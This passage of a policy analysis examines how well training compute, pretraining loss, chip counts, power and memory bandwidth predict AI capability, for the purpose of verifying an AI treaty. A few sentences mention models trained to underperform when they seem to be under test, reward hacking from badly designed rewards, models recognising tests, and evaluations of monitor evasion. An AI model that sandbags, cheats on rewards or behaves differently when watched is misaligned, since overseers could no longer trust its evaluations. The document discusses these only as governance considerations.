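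Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a training cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would already allow models that advance the frontier. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some used much less. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. If both figures are right, Anthropic surpassed the previous year's best models with a fifth or less of the compute used to train one of them.

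McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after pretraining (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). But a commenter there points out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic also has an interest in looking efficient. Still, since June it has recommended that American rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, a change McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

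Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discloses Anthropic's pretraining losses too. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that training FLOP has become a much worse guide to capability than loss is. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, he also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments and making training data. His views therefore weaken the case for relying on a cap for each run much more than the case for limiting a developer's total compute.

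### Reasoning, thinking time and distillation

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards it for good results. OpenAI used this to produce its "reasoning" models, such as o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. 机器之心 gives these pretraining losses, as published by OpenAI, and scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI:

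| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the ECI score rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. The best ECI score rises by about 16.6 points a year, so this is about 16 months of progress at that rate. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, so total FLOP can rise even when loss stays the same. But it gives developers a way to use compute that the original scaling laws did not describe. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster around April 2024, roughly when the use of reasoning models and reinforcement learning began to grow quickly.

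Part of the gain comes from compute used to answer questions, which training FLOP doesn't count. A reasoning model uses more compute for each answer, and its owner can often choose how much. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, estimated that using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer can replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could then perform some tasks as well as one trained with 10²⁷. The ECI includes this effect because, as *Frontier Lag* notes, it uses each model's best score on a benchmark across all levels of thinking effort. Some of the scatter in the relationship between training FLOP and ECI therefore comes from differences in how much compute the models used per answer.

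Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can add ability for almost no FLOP. DeepSeek tested it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), starting from a model with 32 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, the model solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition. With training on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, it solved 72.6%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took

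6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 800,000 × 5,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or about 0.02% of what pretraining had taken. A cap on each training run would hardly register this. The European Commission counts the computing used to make private synthetic data, but an inspector would have to know that the stronger model had supplied it, and that model might belong to a foreign company.

### Where more compute still helped

Larger training runs still improve capability. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o was a reasoning model, but GPT-4.5 was larger, had a lower loss and scored 10 points higher. It scored lower than o3 only because o3 was a reasoning model, and developers can combine reasoning with a large training run.

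In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that its Gemini 4 Argon model was above its long-run trend in ability and credited more compute and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This explanation doesn't establish how much each contributed, and the extra compute could have been used for experiments as well as the training run.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Either better algorithms or more compute could explain the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then did so all at once, while also applying two years of accumulated research. If so, much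 of the sudden improvement is a delayed return on compute. The post is informed guesswork, and OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the training FLOP for each model.

### Limiting ability instead of FLOP

If FLOP is a loose guide to ability, a treaty could try to limit ability itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes comparing developers by perplexity. According to 机器之心's summary, he argues that this single number covers a broad range of abilities, stays useful after models have mastered the usual tests, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

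On November 30 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on the idea by proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

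Kaplan replied four days later, accepting loss as a research tool but identifying three faults with using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A loss limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

In the table above, the correlation between loss and ability among the four older models is 0.08, which is practically zero. Adding GPT-6.2 Astra changes it to −0.88, close to a perfect −1. Five models are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the narrow range of the four older models has the same effect here as it does with FLOP.

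Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* used a larger sample of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in ECI. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models when loss was not held fixed. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, particularly since companies facing a cap would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

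Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining or training for a slightly different goal, then recovering the lost ability during reinforcement learning. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Making a model score badly on tests of useful work is harder for a company, because customers pay for that work and not for low loss, so the company would have to sell a worse product or lie. This protection would be weaker in a treaty, because a government that kept a model for its own use could train it to do badly whenever it appeared to be under test.

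Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's audits of four recent Claude models found the least misbehavior in the one with the strongest pretraining. He calls this finding preliminary because that model was also the best at recognizing when it was being tested. He proposes instead to keep loss as an early warning and add a broad index of ability, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models.

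The companies' loss figures aren't yet comparable. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code, and Anthropic reports 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 on a different scale. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. A common test could make the figures comparable. Ivanov adjusted for the tokens and found that using web pages or code made little difference to the main result.

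Measuring loss would also take little compute for a verifier with access to the model. Running 10 million tokens of fresh text through a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or ten minutes on a server with eight H100s. It would be harder to make sure that the developer has handed over its best model, and a state with a secret model would not submit it. A limit on ability could therefore replace a FLOP limit only for declared models. For undeclared ones, the verifier would still have to estimate how much training the available hardware could have done.

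## How well chip count, memory and power predict what a developer or country can build

The number of chips a developer has limits the largest model it could train, but doesn't determine how much training it will do. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. If it had put them all into one model for 90 days, at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, the run would have reached

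1,743,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Grok 4's training run, the largest known to Epoch AI, was less than a tenth of that size, and its developer, xAI, had far fewer chips than OpenAI.

### How developers divide their chips

Developers divide their chips between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to press reports that Epoch AI compiled, so R&D got about 60%.

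Most R&D compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the developer never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much went to the final training runs of released models:

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
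| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. The share of MiniMax's spending that went to final training runs is particularly uncertain because one video model accounts for about 40% of its training cost, and that model could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. These shares are of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations because they tend to keep chips busier than experiments do.

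OpenAI's total bill for cloud computing in 2024 was about $6.8 billion, and final training runs took roughly 7% of it. An observer who assumed the whole fleet was training one model would have overestimated the compute used for that run about fourteenfold. But a treaty verifier couldn't rely on the 7%, because a government in a hurry could stop experiments, cut off customers and put nearly all its compute into one run.

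A developer also uses the experiments to find better training methods, which affect what it can build later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of an AI treaty, assumes that four times as much research compute doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, halving a country's research chips would slow its progress by only about 29%. The assumption is not based on a measurement, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

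### Comparing the leading American labs

Counting the chips each company owns would give a very misleading ranking. Google owned about five million H100e at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little and rented nearly all their compute. Epoch AI therefore estimates how much each lab uses. The last column lists the largest site that the lab's owner or main supplier had in an Epoch AI list from November 2026. (The higher figure given earlier for Colossus 2 is a later one.)

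| Lab | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Largest site (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Abilene, 1,019,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Pryor, 637,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | New Carlisle, 818,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | under 637,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Colossus 2, 1,112,000 |

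Developers' ranking by compute doesn't match their ranking by ability very well. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of DeepMind in agentic coding, where a model carries out programming tasks on its own, and described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. Anthropic was therefore stronger than its place in the table suggests. But the estimated ranges for Anthropic's and DeepMind's compute overlap so much that Anthropic may have had more.

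The size of a lab's largest site is no better a predictor. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five at the end of 2025 but now has the largest site. It also agreed to rent all of its older Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, so a competitor now uses some of its chips.

Five labs are too few to test whether compute predicts ability. If they showed a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from −0.68 to 0.96, which includes both strong negative and strong positive correlations. The labs are also too similar in size, with compute that typically differs by a factor of only 1.5, compared with a factor of 10 for models of all sizes in the earlier example. Under that example's assumptions (12 points of ability for each tenfold increase in compute and a spread of 10 points from everything else), the expected correlation among these labs is about 0.21. Detecting it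 reliably would take around 175 labs.

No published study appears to have directly tested how well chip holdings or power predict capability. The closest is probably *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which relates the errors of individual models to their training compute while allowing for differences between developers and periods. It leaves out reasoning models because data on the compute they use while reasoning are unavailable. Even data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

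Following the same labs over several years would add data points, but with the same bias as comparing training FLOP across years. OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold in two years, while training methods also improved.

### Chinese labs

Comparing Chinese labs is harder still, because Epoch AI's estimates of compute use cover only American developers so far, and no similar public estimate seems to exist for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Epoch AI found from job postings that start-ups such as Moonshot can rent compute from Chinese cloud companies, so the chips they use may be included in another company's count.

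National figures suggest a large gap between China and the United States. The earlier estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China is only slightly more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. IEEE ComSoc's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) reports that China's main internet companies invested about $57 billion in 2025, compared with roughly $400 billion for the largest cloud companies, which are mostly American.

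The gap in ability is smaller than those figures suggest. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh as much compute would be about 17 months behind if ability depended only on compute. But IEEE ComSoc cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind on average. In July 2026, *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) described Chinese models as competitive with American ones on capability and much cheaper. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

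Distillation and published research probably explain part of the difference. The comparison is also rough, because investment isn't the same as compute, and Chinese companies' spending doesn't include the foreign data centers where they rent chips. A comparison of only two leading countries can't establish how much compute matters, but it suggests that a sevenfold spending advantage need not produce a very long lead.

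A shortage of compute can still limit how many people can use a good model. Moonshot paused new subscriptions when its servers were nearly at capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

### Why the number of chips misleads

Total computing speed is proportional to the number of chips of a given model, but speed per chip varies widely between models. One hundred thousand chips would be about as fast as 15,000 Nvidia H100s if they were Nvidia H20s, 76,000 if they were Huawei 910Cs, and 250,000 if they were Nvidia B200s. A verifier that knew only the number of chips could therefore be wrong about their total speed by a factor of about 17.

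If two owners were capped at the same number of chips, the one with Nvidia B200s would have more than three times the computing speed of the one with Huawei 910Cs. Huawei partly makes up for its slower chips by connecting more of them into one system, and a cap on chip numbers would discourage this.

### Why power misleads

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared the two systems:

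| Quantity | Huawei's system as a multiple of Nvidia's |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.3 |
| Power | 4.1 |
| Memory | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 |
| Computing speed, 16-bit | almost 2 |

Huawei's system is less than twice as fast as Nvidia's, but an analyst who knew only how much power each system uses would expect it to be about four times as fast. Power is a better predictor of memory than of speed. On equal power, Huawei's system would have about 40% of the Nvidia system's computing speed but 83% of its memory.

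Power also becomes less informative as chips improve. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centers grew 9.5-fold, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Their computing speed grew faster, about 17-fold, because the newer chips did more computation per watt.

The size of the gap between two American labs can depend on the measure used. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 74% as much power capacity as OpenAI and 68% as much computing speed, but it had spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. Anthropic's power figure is also uncertain because it comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors.

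These estimates can't show whether power or computing speed better predicts ability, because Epoch AI calculated both labs' speeds mainly from their power. For OpenAI, it also estimated speed from cloud spending. The two estimates were close for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100e, but further apart for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

### Memory and the H20

Running a finished model depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. To write each token of an answer, an ordinary model has to read nearly all of its parameters. If these take up 70 gigabytes, an H100, which reads about 3,300 gigabytes per second, can write at most

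3,300 ÷ 70 ≈ 47 tokens per second

for one user. The chip can write to many users with each reading, so its total output is much higher, but its arithmetic units may still spend most of their time waiting.

Reinforcement learning has the same bottleneck, because the model must write many attempts at a task before learning from them. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) reports that the H100's matrix-multiplying units were active 10% of the time while the model was writing and 56% while it was learning from the results. Writing took more than half of each training step in the paper's H100 tests, so much of the speed counted in an H100e total was idle.

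The H20 shows how different a chip can look when the job depends on memory. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL-Hex*, compared it with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed. For each dollar of rental cost, the H20 was 2.72 times as good at writing attempts, but the H800 was 3.12 times as good at learning from them. An H20 cost $1.85 an hour and an H800 cost $5.28, so for each chip,

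writing: 2.72 × 1.85 ÷ 5.28 ≈ 95% of an H800

learning: 1.85 ÷ 5.28 ÷ 3.12 ≈ 11% of an H800.

In H100 equivalents (H100e), an H20 counts as about 15% of an H100, which is fairly close to its relative performance in training but far too low for generating text. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e, but judging by the tests, they could generate as much text as 1.4 million H800s. The tests used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the ratio could be quite different for the largest models.

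A treaty limit on computing speed could therefore still allow a large capacity for generating text. A cap of 100,000 H100e would allow about 670,000 H20s, which could generate as much text as more than 600,000 H800s. A state could use them to serve a model to many more people, or for the text-generation stage of reinforcement learning. It would still want faster chips for the other stage. Yan and colleagues found that a mixture of H20s and H800s finished reinforcement learning 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as a similarly priced fleet of either chip alone.

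According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan a similar split, running finished models on Huawei chips and keeping their Nvidia chips for training.

National and world totals also suggest that the capacity to run models can change without a matching change in computing speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing speed had grown 2.6-fold. It also uses total memory bandwidth as a rough measure of the world's capacity to serve AI models.

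The importance of memory bandwidth depends on the job. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) finds that fast memory is most useful for generating a few long texts, while cheaper chips with slower memory can generate many short ones at once. Memory is also a poor predictor of pretraining, which relies mainly on arithmetic. A treaty meant to limit both training and running models would probably need to count both computing speed and memory bandwidth.

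### Chips that serve another country

Because companies can rent chips abroad, a country's total depends on whether a verifier counts chips by location or by user. By the earlier estimates, China's total is over 50% higher if it includes chips Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the United States hosts about 75% of the computing speed in its dataset, but notes that customers elsewhere can use many of those machines remotely.

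Zakaria, who made ChinaTalk's estimate, thinks that long-distance delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using chips rented overseas for large training runs. A reader replied that China's limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The reader's argument seems stronger, because chips training a model mostly exchange data with other chips in the same data center, so the distance to the customer has little effect on that traffic.

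Access to rented chips is less secure than access to chips at home, because the owner or host government can cut it off. A treaty could therefore count rented chips separately and require cloud companies to report how much compute each foreign customer uses. But cutting off a customer would not undo finished training, because the customer could already have copied the model to computers at home.
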